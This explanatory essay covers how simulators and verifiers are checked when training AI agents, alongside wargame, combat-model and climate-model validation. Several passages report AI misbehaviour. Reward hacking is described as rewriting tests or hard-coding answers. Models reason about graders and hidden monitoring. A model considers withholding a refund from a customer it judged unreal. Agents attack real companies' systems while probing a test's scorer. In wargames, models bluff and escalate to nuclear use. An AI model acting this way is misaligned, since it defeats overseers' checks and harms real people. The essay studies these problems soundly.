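The individual mistakes are more informative. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after being reminded of the policy it had written. Vending-Bench was designed to detect failures to keep track of earlier decisions.

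Petersson describes a subtler error at the café. Asked to justify the opening hours, the agent studied past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because nobody bought anything outside them, although the café had never opened at other times. This is the problem of unrecorded actions described earlier. The agent could have observed and corrected, as the robots did, by opening an hour early for a week, but it did not recognize that it needed an experiment.

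Each real business also runs only once. The café lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better under GPT-5.5, but Gemini ran it during the unusual demand that followed the opening publicity. Even the vending machines provide limited evidence, as Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists only seven, with combined sales of more than $14,000. Correlations between simulated and real performance have been measured for robots, but none is available for shops.

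Andon Labs is trying to get repeated trials by copying a real business partway through. The copied agent keeps its real history, but everything after the copy is simulated. MBPO similarly started its short simulated runs from states the agent had reached in the real environment. In one test, Andon Labs copied an AI-run radio station and repeated a listener's request for a song associated with Nazi marches, with 25 trials for each model. Grok 4.3 played it in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. With only 25 trials, never playing the song is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%.

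Petersson reports that these copies also made agents less likely to recognize the simulation, especially in the first few turns. In an ordinary simulation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real, and such a test cannot show how the model would treat a real customer.

### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

Software repair avoids some of these problems because the agent can work on real code. The verifier is usually the project's own tests, but maintainers also care whether the code is readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the project.

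In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready to use without further work. The usual faults were missing tests, missing documentation and poor code quality.

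In a larger METR study in 2026, project maintainers reviewed AI-written solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of real software problems. They would have rejected about half, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human-written code that projects had already accepted. The agents could not revise their work after a review, as a human programmer would, and the newest agent was from 2025. The study shows that test scores overstated how much of the code was ready to use, but not that the agents couldn't have fixed it.

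The gap is more serious than a measurement error when tests are used to train an agent. Training rewards any code that passes the tests, so if readable code earns nothing extra, the agent has no incentive to learn to write it.

### Learning about the grader

Reward hacking is scoring well by exploiting flaws in the verifier rather than errors in the simulated world. A coding agent working on a perfect copy of a program can still cheat, for example by rewriting the tests or hard-coding the expected answers.

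An agent can exploit a verifier more easily if it works out how the verifier operates. In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described a related pattern in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. Over part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the model's written reasoning increasingly referred to rewards, hidden tests and monitoring, and the model searched its environment more often for a supposed grader. Newer training runs have shown a similar increase.

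The model was also tested on whether it behaves as intended. The share of attempts in which it mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no such tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, since metagaming also increased in a test where reasoning length stayed roughly constant.

An agent can metagame without cheating. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking stayed very rare throughout the training they studied. Guessing correctly what the grader wants can also lead to good work, if the grader rewards good work. But transfer could suffer if the agent has learned to satisfy an expected grader rather than to do what the job requires. Its behaviour could then change in a real office where it expects nobody to check.

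Later training reduced metagaming unevenly. On a test that tempts the model to falsify records, it fell from 54.9% of attempts to 2.7% in the released model. On an impossible coding task, it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether a large fall means the model stopped reasoning this way or merely stopped writing it down. In samples of actual use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT responses.

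### How long the long horizons are

Many developers give agents partial credit along the way, in the belief that a single verdict at the end provides too little feedback for long tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), published in September, argues that the real shortage is of attempts. Its method, CANOPY, runs an agent n times on the same task, gives 1 for complete success and 0 for anything else, and reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the agent learns nothing from that group. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of a useful mixture is

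P = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a task with a 5% success rate, eight attempts give a useful mixture of successes and failures 34% of the time, and 32 attempts give one 81% of the time.

The experiment trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on 90 AppWorld tasks. Its average success rate on new tasks rose from 22.8% to 79.5%. A version that received partial credit scored 1.8 points lower, but each version was trained only once, so the difference could be noise. The trained model also did better in a single attempt than the original model in the best of four. This counts somewhat against the view of Chae and colleagues that training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable, although four attempts are too few to show everything the original model could do.

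The tasks were short by the standards of a business. Each episode allowed up to 50 turns in training and 100 in the final test, with each turn consisting of writing a program, running it and reading the result. A second experiment, on software repair, used 80 turns and raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 31.3% to 47.9%. By comparison, Vending-Bench runs to 2,000 messages, and the Generals.io agent learned from wins and losses alone over games of about 730 turns. So the result supports training on final outcomes for tasks with dozens of steps, but the experiments didn't include projects that last for months.

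CANOPY also depends on being able to restart tasks quickly. Over 90 rounds of training, the agent attempted each task 2,880 times from the same starting point. If each round used real year-long business plans, training would take 90 years. Harder tasks would need larger groups of attempts. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, it takes about 1,600 attempts to have an 80% chance of at least one success. A simulator could supply those attempts, but its customers would have to behave like real ones and its verifier would have to score the attempts correctly.

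### When a test reaches the real world

A simulated workplace also has to stay separate from the real one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was inside a simulation when it tried to contact the FBI in Vending-Bench, but in 2026 several tests of newer agents reached real systems. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during wrongly configured security tests. The same month, OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

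METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Such an agent can cause damage just by treating real computers as a source of information about its score, even if it does not mistake the world for a simulation.

These incidents make it harder to give agents realistic practice. Practising with real websites, email and customers would avoid many of the simulator's errors, but developers could no longer undo the agent's mistakes by restarting. Developers can seal the environment more tightly, though an agent that practises only in a sealed copy gets no feedback from the people the copy leaves out.

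## The record of wargames and combat simulations

Armies have practised against simulated enemies for about two hundred years, so there is a long record of using simulation in place of rare and destructive events. The record covers two methods. In a human wargame, people play commanders or governments, and umpires rule on what happens. These games mainly explore what people might decide. In a combat model, equations or a computer program forecast losses from the numbers of troops and weapons. Many exercises combine the two, with people making the decisions and a model computing the results.

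### Lanchester's laws

The best-known combat equations come from the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published them in 1916. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives the main result in a few lines. Suppose a red force of R units fights a green force of G units, and each unit destroys r or g enemy units per unit of time. Then

dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, green's numbers reach zero first. A force's strength is therefore its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, which is why this is called the square law.

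If 1,000 units fight 800 equally effective ones to the end, the larger force has √(1,000² − 800²) = 600 left. It loses 400 while destroying 800, because its advantage grows as the battle goes on. The smaller force would need units 1.56 times as effective to fight to a draw. If the 800 arrived in two groups of 400, the larger force could defeat each group in turn and finish with about 825.

The square law assumes that every unit can aim at any enemy. When both sides fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies, and only 200 of the same 1,000 units would survive. Under a third version, the logarithmic law, a side's losses depend only on its own numbers. A planner who chose the wrong law could badly misjudge how many units would survive. Many of the US Army's simulations still used modified versions of these equations in 2017.

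### Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and Kursk

The square law seemed to pass its first serious test. Engel (1954), in *A Verification of Lanchester's Law*, applied it to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 and judged the fit by eye. Stymfal (2022), in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law*, repeated the work and found that Engel's equations accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the number of American troops in action.

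This is weaker evidence than it looks. The best linear version accounted for 90% and the best logarithmic version for 94%, and many mixtures of the laws exceeded 99%. Daily casualty records exist only for the Americans. Engel knew that about 21,500 Japanese troops began the battle and almost none remained at the end, and he used that outcome to set his coefficients. The number of troops in action is also a running total, which hides daily fluctuations. When Stymfal calculated the American loss coefficient day by day, it varied widely and drifted downwards, although it should be constant under the law.

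Better data exist for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the tank battle at Kursk in 1943, for which historians have reconstructed daily figures for both armies. *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) notes that such two-sided records are very rare and concludes that the linear law fits the Ardennes data best. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) finds that neither the linear nor the square law fits.

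Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain the disagreement. Many versions of the equations fit the two battles about equally well, so small differences in method change which one fits best, and none of the basic laws fits particularly well. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, report that all three laws accounted for only about 10% of the variation at Kursk in Lucas and Turkes's study.

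Another study got much better results at Kursk by dividing the battle into four phases, such as the attack on prepared defences and the withdrawal. Pincombe and colleagues report that all three laws then accounted for about 80% of the variation. Using the average losses in each phase also accounted for about 80%, so the equations added nothing once the type of fighting was known. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) had found much the same in the Korean War, where the data from one campaign fitted both a series of three square-law battles and three periods of constant casualties.

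Pincombe and colleagues also found that each side's losses at Kursk followed its own numbers more closely than the enemy's. One possible reason is that commanders send more troops where they expect heavier fighting. The records would then mix the effect of a decision with the reasons for it, as they do for the shop that cuts prices only when sales are falling. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this fully explains their result. They also found that the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired on most days was unrelated to the number of German soldiers, which undermines the assumption that a larger force shoots more.

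MacKay concludes that such fitted equations are of little use for predicting a particular battle, though he values the simple law because it makes students think about when to concentrate forces. Larger combat models have had few tests. The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says that the US Army used the Ardennes data to check one of its models, which it has since retired, and that nobody has used the Kursk data to validate a combat model. The institute promotes a rival method, so it has an interest in making this point.

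### Forecasts for the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War was an unusually clear test, because many analysts published casualty forecasts before the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The figures below come from The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) and *Forecasting Approaches in Operations Desert Shield and Desert Storm* (2020) by Anderson, an army officer. Casualties include the wounded.

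| Forecaster | Basis | American losses |
|---|---|---|
| US Third Army | Army planning methods | Up to 20,000 casualties in five days |
| Joshua Epstein, Brookings Institution | Computer model | 3,000 to 16,000 casualties |
| Barry Posen, political scientist | Rates from earlier wars | 4,000 to 10,000 casualties |
| Trevor Dupuy, retired colonel | Model based on historical battles | 3,337 casualties |
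| John Mearsheimer, political scientist | Judgement of both armies' quality | Fewer than 1,000 killed |
| Outcome | | 519 casualties, of whom 102 were killed |

The Third Army's figure was nearly 40 times too high, and Dupuy's, the best of the numerical forecasts, was more than six times too high. Counts of the dead vary with what they include, but the high forecasts were wrong by any reasonable count. Brookings' *Counting Casualties* gives just under 400 deaths, many of them from accidents and friendly fire.

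Mearsheimer made the most accurate forecast without using a model. He compared the quality of the two armies and expected a victory within a week, and the ground war lasted 100 hours. But even he did not foresee the long air campaign that preceded it, and a forecast of "fewer than 1,000" deaths is easier to get right than a single number.

Epstein defended his model by telling the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Iraqis "didn't resist". That fairly describes why the forecast failed, but whether an army will fight is one of the main things a war planner needs to know. Past wars offered little guidance because the coalition's loss rate was less than a tenth that of earlier mechanized attackers. A model trained on the earlier battles would have had to predict far outside its data.

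The first Pentagon estimates are harder to score because they probably assumed a frontal attack by a smaller force. The Dupuy Institute reports that concern about casualties helped persuade the Bush administration to approve a larger flanking attack instead. The estimates may have been correct for the original plan, but nobody can check. The change of plan does not excuse the army's personnel planners, who still expected 20,000 casualties in mid-February, long after the plan had changed.

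Brookings' *Estimating Casualties in a War to Overthrow Saddam* points out that nearly all the outside forecasts expected a short, decisive war with far fewer casualties than Korea or Vietnam. They were right about that, which was enough to help someone decide whether to fight but not how many hospital beds to ship.

In the same year, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal of RAND published a white paper, *The Base of Sand Problem*. They argued that the Pentagon was building ever more elaborate models on a weak empirical foundation, because it had done too little research on how combat works. Adding detail to such a model makes it look more realistic without making it more accurate, and a larger computer only makes it run faster.

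### Vietnam and Ukraine

Human wargames have sometimes done better. In the Sigma games of the 1960s, American officials met at the Pentagon to play the governments and forces involved in Vietnam. Almost every game ended in a communist victory or in a stalemate that led to protests in the United States. The first, in February 1962, led to the conclusion that American intervention would fail. After a game in April 1964, the conclusion was that bombing would have little effect on the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the south, who needed only 15 tons of supplies a day.

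These were good forecasts, made before the United States sent large numbers of combat troops. It is hard to know how much credit the games deserve, because the players were chosen for their knowledge of the region and may already have expected the same outcomes. A less realistic game in 1966 began with North Vietnam short of food, militarily weakened and willing to scale down the war. Good feedback is also useless if nobody acts on it, and the United States escalated despite the earlier forecasts.

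Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian forces never took the city and withdrew from the area after about five weeks. The public doesn't know which combat models, if any, the estimate relied on. But like the Gulf War forecasts, it overrated an army whose size and equipment made it look powerful, and the number of tanks an army has is a poor guide to whether their crews are well led or willing to fight.

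### Why remembered successes mislead

Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific in the Second World War, paid wargaming its most famous tribute. Long afterwards, he said that officers at the Naval War College had played the war with Japan in so many ways that nothing in it surprised them except the kamikaze attacks. The games may have been excellent preparation, since an officer who has met many situations will recognize more of them. But the remark doesn't show that the games predicted the war, though it is usually quoted as proof that they did. If hundreds of games produced many different wars, one of them was likely to resemble the real one, and nobody could have known in advance which. Nimitz was also speaking from memory about games that had turned out to be useful.

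People tend to retell the games that came true. The Seattle Times' *Prophets And Losses* (1991) reported that both Mearsheimer and Dupuy claimed success after the Gulf War. In early March 2022, the organizers of a game at Marine Corps University published an article on how closely their simulated invasion of Ukraine had matched the opening days of the real one. They had played the game before the invasion, so it was a genuine forecast, but they would probably have been less inclined to write about an equally careful game that ended with Russian troops in Kyiv.

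The Dupuy Institute (2017) asked the same question about its own record of three successful casualty forecasts, for the Gulf, Bosnia and Iraq. It calculates that a competent expert who is right two thirds of the time would, by luck, get three forecasts in a row right about 30% of the time. Counting three successes also means treating the Gulf forecast as correct, although it was six times too high. Selection makes the problem worse, because a group with a successful record is more likely to be invited to testify again. If ten groups each made three forecasts by tossing a coin, there would be a 74% chance that at least one group got all three right.

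A fair assessment needs a list of all the games, including those that failed, and the Pentagon has had trouble keeping one. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, reported in 2023 that wargamers had no standard education or qualifications, and that people who design wargames for the Pentagon had trouble getting data from earlier games. Secrecy is part of the reason the data is hard to get, but as a result even the organizations that run the games can't easily work out how often the games are right.

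### Sunken ships that returned

Two stories about umpires who returned sunken ships to play show how easily people can misread even a well-known wargame. Japanese officers rehearsed the attack on Midway in May 1942, a month before the battle. In the usual account, the umpire rolled dice and ruled that two Japanese carriers had sunk, but Admiral Matome Ugaki reduced the number of hits so that only one was lost. That carrier reappeared in the next phase of the game. Japan lost four carriers in the real battle, so the game looks like a warning that Ugaki suppressed.

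The story comes mainly from a postwar book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, and historians have found other parts of Fuchida's account unreliable. Ugaki's ruling also concerned an attack by land-based bombers. In the real battle, aircraft from Midway hit none of the carriers, and dive bombers from American carriers sank all four. Although Ugaki was wrong about the battle, he may therefore have been right to doubt the dice result for that attack.

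Millennium Challenge 2002 has a much fuller record. It was a three-week American exercise that cost $250 million and combined a computer simulation with live troops. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs it from the official report and interviews with the main participants. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the red team, which played a country that most people took to be Iraq or Iran. He expected an American attack and struck first, with missiles launched from land, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. In the simulation, his attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier, within about ten minutes. The exercise's commander, General Buck Kernan, ordered the ships refloated.

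Thousands of real troops were waiting to practise a landing and had only a 36-hour window to do it. That is a more innocent explanation for the refloating than the popular one, that the Pentagon cheated to avoid an embarrassing defeat. The blue team also learned from the disaster and fought off the red team's later attacks.

Later interventions are harder to defend. Controllers forbade the red team to shoot at transport aircraft and ordered it to place its air defences in the open, where the blue team could destroy them. Van Riper gave up command on the sixth day. Officials then announced that the exercise had validated all eleven military concepts it tested. According to the later official report, however, the controllers had constrained the red team "to the point where the end state was scripted".

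Participants did learn from the exercise. The losing commander, General B. B. Bell, later set up at least 20 red teams of his own, and the National Security Archive (2024) quotes an article saying that the report prompted internal warnings about low-tech attacks. But the ten-minute battle is weak evidence about how a real fleet would fare. It was a single run of a program whose rules nobody had tested against such an attack. The blue team had weapons that did not yet exist, and neither side could begin an attack at night.

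### Experiments with role-play

Controlled comparisons are more useful than famous cases, which cannot establish how accurate games are. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong ran the best-known comparisons, using real conflicts that most people would not recognize, including a nurses' pay dispute, a takeover bid for a telephone company and a quarrel between countries over river water. Participants read a description and picked the outcome from a short list. In the role-play version, groups of students took the parts of the opposing sides and negotiated, and their decision counted as the forecast.

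| Study | Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Green, 2002 (six conflicts) | Unaided judgement | 28% |
| | Game theorists | 37% |
| | Role-play by students | 64% |
| Green and Armstrong, 2011 (nine conflicts) | Guessing | 28% |
| | Experts imagining each side's view | 31% |
| | Students imagining each side's view | 33% |
| | Role-play by students | 60% |

Role-playing a negotiation is very different from imagining it, because other people supply the replies that one person would otherwise have to guess, including some that person may never have considered.

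Commentators on the 2002 study questioned whether it had tested game theory itself or only the guesses of people who know it. The samples are also smaller than they look. Green's study included 158 role-play forecasts, but they covered only six conflicts, and all the groups in a conflict worked from the same description. The researchers wrote those descriptions after the conflicts had ended, so their choice of details may have favoured the actual outcomes. The evidence would be stronger if someone ran role-plays of many unresolved conflicts and published the forecasts before the outcomes were known.

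Role-play also produced the wrong decision about 40% of the time. If a crisis depended on five decisions in a row, and role-play had a 60% chance of predicting each one correctly, it would predict all five about 8% of the time. Role-play is therefore useful for predicting the next decision but much less useful for predicting how a long war will end.

### How assumptions decide a war over Taiwan

A more transparent way to use games is to play the same war many times under different assumptions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, did this in *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), which reports 24 games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. In most of them the invasion failed, but the United States and Japan lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. The United States also needed to use bases in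 Japan, because most of its fighter aircraft could not take part effectively without them.

The most important assumptions were therefore political, and no combat model can predict what a president or a Japanese prime minister would decide. The share of games that China lost depended on how many games CSIS chose to play under each set of assumptions, so it can't be read as a probability. All 24 games also used the same rules for how well missiles and defences work, so repeating the game could not reveal an error in those rules. The results are more useful as a list of conditions on which Taiwan's survival might depend.

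### Language models as players

Wargames with human players are slow to organize, so they produce very little feedback for a learning machine. Language models could play thousands of games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight copies of a language model each governed an imaginary country for two simulated weeks. Their options ranged from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. All five models tested tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict. They often started arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

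Those models are now far out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models reasoned about their opponents' beliefs and sometimes announced intentions they didn't mean to carry out. They also used nuclear weapons readily, though seldom in an all-out attack, and none ever chose to give in.

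Neither result shows what the models would do with real weapons. A model may treat a nuclear crisis as a story that needs a climax, and people also take risks in games that they would avoid if lives were at stake. Researchers have to compare models and people in the same game to judge whether models are realistic stand-ins.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) did this with national security experts and a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they had to simulate a discussion among the players or just state a team's decision. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and interaction may be what made role-play accurate in Green and Armstrong's experiments. The models also failed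 to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds and preferences, so a thousand simulated games could vary much less than a thousand games among people.

The comparison is also limited because it treats the experts' choices as the standard. Experts in a wargame are standing in for leaders in a real crisis, and Green and Armstrong's experts predicted real decisions little better than chance.

American military research organizations are already combining such tools. DARPA's SCEPTER programme aims to have machines search for unfamiliar strategies in fast, simplified simulations, then test the promising ones in more detailed simulators that the military trusts. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory has announced GenWar, a project that connects language models to an established combat simulator. Checking a plan in a second simulator should catch some cases of model exploitation but,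 as with an ensemble, it cannot catch errors that both simulators share. If nobody has tested either simulator against real battles, the planner cannot know how common such errors are.

### What an agent would learn

An agent trained on these games would learn to win them. In a game based on the square law, it would learn to concentrate its forces, which is often a good tactic, but also to fight to the last unit, which real armies rarely do. In a model that ignores morale, it would never learn to make an enemy surrender, although the collapse of Iraqi resistance largely decided the Gulf War. The RAND study of chaos found that very small changes in the starting forces can reverse the winner in some combat models, so some of the agent's training signal would be noise.

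An agent that practises against language models would have the same problem as a Diplomacy program that plays only against copies of itself. It might find threats that reliably make a language model back down, or learn that opponents never back down. Either lesson could be disastrous in a crisis with people. An agent trained under controllers like those of Millennium Challenge would learn which outcomes the sponsor prefers.

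Many wargamers would reply that the purpose of a game is insight, not prediction. The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed crisis games during the Cold War, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A good opponent can think of them. On this view, Van Riper's attack was valuable because it made officers think about swarms of small boats, whether or not the simulation counted the sunken ships correctly.

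The defence is convincing when the learners are people. Bell could take the idea of a surprise attack seriously while ignoring the exact number of ships. But the defence is sometimes an excuse, because an insight is a claim about the world and can be false. An officer who concludes from a game that bombing will work, or that an enemy will back down, has taken a prediction from it, even if the organizers call it an insight.

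Reinforcement learning has no such separation between insight and prediction, because the policy is trained on any error in a game's recorded outcome. Developers could instead use games to generate surprising situations and have experts judge the agent's responses, or they could randomize the rules, as OpenAI did for its robot hand. But OpenAI's engineers could test the result on a real hand within minutes, and they knew roughly how much friction could vary. Plausible ranges are harder to set for a war. In 1990, most forecasters' ranges for American casualties did not include the actual number.

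## Checking simulators where controlled experiments are impossible

Nobody can refight the Gulf War with a different plan to check whether a combat model predicts the new result correctly. Climate scientists, central bankers and epidemiologists have a similar problem, since they can observe only one planet, economy or pandemic. They have still built simulators for decades, and some have kept careful records of how well those simulators performed.

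Checking a simulator involves three jobs. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Calibration adjusts its unknown settings until its output matches existing data. Validation checks whether the simulator matches the real system well enough for a stated use. With an epidemic model, a programmer might verify the code on a simple outbreak that has an exact solution, then calibrate the infection rate so that the model reproduces last month's cases. Validating the model for deciding whether to close schools would require showing that it correctly predicts what closing them does. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that programmers can verify a simulator with a high degree of confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

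### Why a good fit is not proof

In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true. They call such a proof "verification", a stronger sense of the word than the one above. Proof is possible only in a closed system such as mathematics, where nothing outside the stated assumptions can affect the result. A model of groundwater is open, because the flow also depends on rock that nobody has drilled.

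Their example is a person who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay home and revise her paper. Finding her at home the next day doesn't show that it is raining. Similarly, a correct prediction doesn't show that the model is correct, because two of its errors may have cancelled out.

Modellers often tune a model to the first part of a record, test it on the second, and adjust it again when the second part doesn't match. Oreskes and colleagues also criticize this practice, because it turns the test data into more calibration data. They cite a review of five studies that checked groundwater models years later and found that none had accurately predicted the future.

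Rykiel (1996) reports that some authors call validation essential, some call it impossible, and others hold that models can only be invalidated. The dispute is partly about terminology. The logical argument against validation applies to every scientific hypothesis, as Oreskes and colleagues accept, so it cannot be used to tell a good simulator from a bad one. They also accept that confirmation comes in degrees, and that many varied successes make a model more credible. The remaining practical problem is to find tests relevant to the simulator's intended use.

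Checking a simulator against existing data is hard because many different models can fit the same data acceptably, a problem the hydrologist Keith Beven calls equifinality. *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005) reports that good fits to environmental data commonly occur across a wide range of settings, not just near the best one. Making a model more detailed tends to worsen the problem, because each new process adds settings that the existing data cannot determine.

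An example shows why this matters for decisions. Suppose a shop has always advertised its discounts, spending $1,000 on adverts for every dollar off the price. In model A, each dollar off sells 20 more items. In model B, each $1,000 of adverts sells 20 more items and the discount does nothing.

| | Discount | Adverts | Real sales | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | $0 | $0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
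| Past | $1 | $1,000 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Past | $2 | $2,000 | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| Untried | $3 | $0 | Unknown | 160 | 100 |

Both models fit the past perfectly, and so does any weighted average of the two. A thousand more weeks of data under the same policy would not show which is right. Both would correctly forecast next week's sales, as long as the manager kept advertising every discount. But an agent trained inside model A would learn to cancel the adverts, and one trained inside model B would learn to cancel the discounts.

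Beven recommends keeping all the acceptable models and reporting the spread of their predictions, which here would run from 100 to 160 sales. Critics object that the modeller's choice of acceptable models is subjective. The spread also cannot include an explanation nobody has thought of. Still, a planner who saw that range would know to try a discount without adverts for a week before relying on either model.

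### When behaviour changes with the policy

Suppose the shop runs that trial and finds that model A is right. The shop then starts offering a $3 discount every month. Customers learn to wait for the next discount, and many of the extra sales are purchases they would otherwise have made in the weeks between. Model A described their behaviour correctly, but only under the old policy.

The economist Robert Lucas made this a general objection to the economic models of his time in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Those models treated people's responses as fixed, but people act partly on their expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations. Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasts but argued that their success was no evidence that the models could compare untried policies.

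One of his examples is a tax credit for buying equipment. A leading study had estimated its effect by treating any credit as permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have a reason to buy early. For a credit that governments offer often but always withdraw quickly, Lucas calculated that the true effect would exceed the estimate by a factor of about

(2 + r − δ) / (r + δ)

where r is the yearly cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. With r at 14% and δ at 15%, the factor is about 7. For a credit that lasts an average of one year and returns after an average of five, it is about 4.5. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to shrink these figures somewhat.

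He thought economists could still calculate the effects of some policies. If people understand a stable rule, an economist who models their goals and expectations can work out how they will respond to it. Responses to one-off measures are much harder to predict. Some Keynesian economists tested whether such shifts in behaviour explained why unemployment and inflation rose together in the 1970s, and mostly blamed other causes. The size of the effect therefore varies from case to case. It could be large for an agent in training, since training is meant to find policies that nobody has tried.

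### Substitutes for an experiment

Researchers who can't run a controlled experiment have five main substitutes:

| Substitute | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Failure to reproduce known events | Tuning to those events, and errors that cancel out |
| Forecast recorded in advance | Overfitting to the past, and overconfidence | Wrong effects for actions that nobody takes |
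| Test of a component | A wrong rule for one part of the system | Missing parts, and wrong interactions between parts |
| Natural experiment | A wrong response to one real change | Wrong responses to other changes |
| Comparison of independent models | Conclusions that depend on one team's assumptions | Mistakes that all the teams share |

A natural experiment is an event that changes one thing in a system while leaving most others alone. If a printing fault cancelled the shop's adverts during a sale, that week's sales would show whether model A or model B was right. In 2001 the American government posted tax rebates in an order set by the second-to-last digit of each person's Social Security number, which is effectively random. Economists compared households that had received the money with those still waiting, and estimated that people spent 20% to 40% of it on food, clothing and other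 nondurable goods within about three months. An economic simulator should reproduce that figure, but one that does could still be wrong about a permanent tax cut.

The strongest evidence combines several substitutes for a controlled experiment. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in June 1991, James Hansen's group at NASA forecast that the dust would cool the planet by about half a degree Celsius by late 1992, and the planet cooled by roughly that much. The forecast could not have been tuned to the outcome, and the eruption's effect was large enough to stand out from ordinary variation. But this tested only two years of the climate's response, and greenhouse gases act over many decades.

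### Climate projections since 1970

Climate models have existed long enough for their early projections to be checked against later observations. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections, the earliest published in 1970, with the warming that followed each one up to 2017. It avoids relying on hindcasts because modellers sometimes tune their models to the past data that hindcasts are tested against. Ten projections were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three too little.

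A projection can fail because its physics is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. To separate the two, Hausfather and colleagues calculated how much each model warmed for a given forcing, which is a change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other influences:

implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × ΔT / ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. If forcing rises by 1.85 and the temperature by 0.9°C, the implied warming is 1.8°C. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations, including the middle scenario that Hansen's group published in 1988, which had overstated the warming because it assumed too much forcing.

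The record is good, but the count of 14 consistent projections out of 17 slightly overstates it. Several projections came from the same model under different scenarios. A projection also counts as consistent if the 95% range for its difference from observations includes zero, a test that is easier to pass when the observations are uncertain.

Four projections from the 1970s also got the temperature right partly by luck. They left out the time oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low. These errors cancelled out, as Oreskes and colleagues warned can happen, and researchers found them only by examining temperature and forcing separately. The climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2019) concludes that current models are getting things right "for mostly the right reasons", though it says climate sensitivity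 is still uncertain.

The task also suited a simulator unusually well. Global temperature is an average, so the chaos that limits weather forecasts matters much less. How carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light doesn't depend on people's expectations, so Lucas's objection applies only to the emissions.

### Central-bank models

Economists responded to Lucas by building models in which simulated households and firms plan ahead and take the central bank's policy into account. Central banks now use these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models widely. In *How Useful Are Estimated DSGE Model Forecasts for Central Bankers?*, Edge and Gürkaynak (2010) tested a leading DSGE model on the American economy from 1992 to 2006. They gave it only the data available at each date and compared its forecasts with those of a statistical model and the Federal Reserve's staff.

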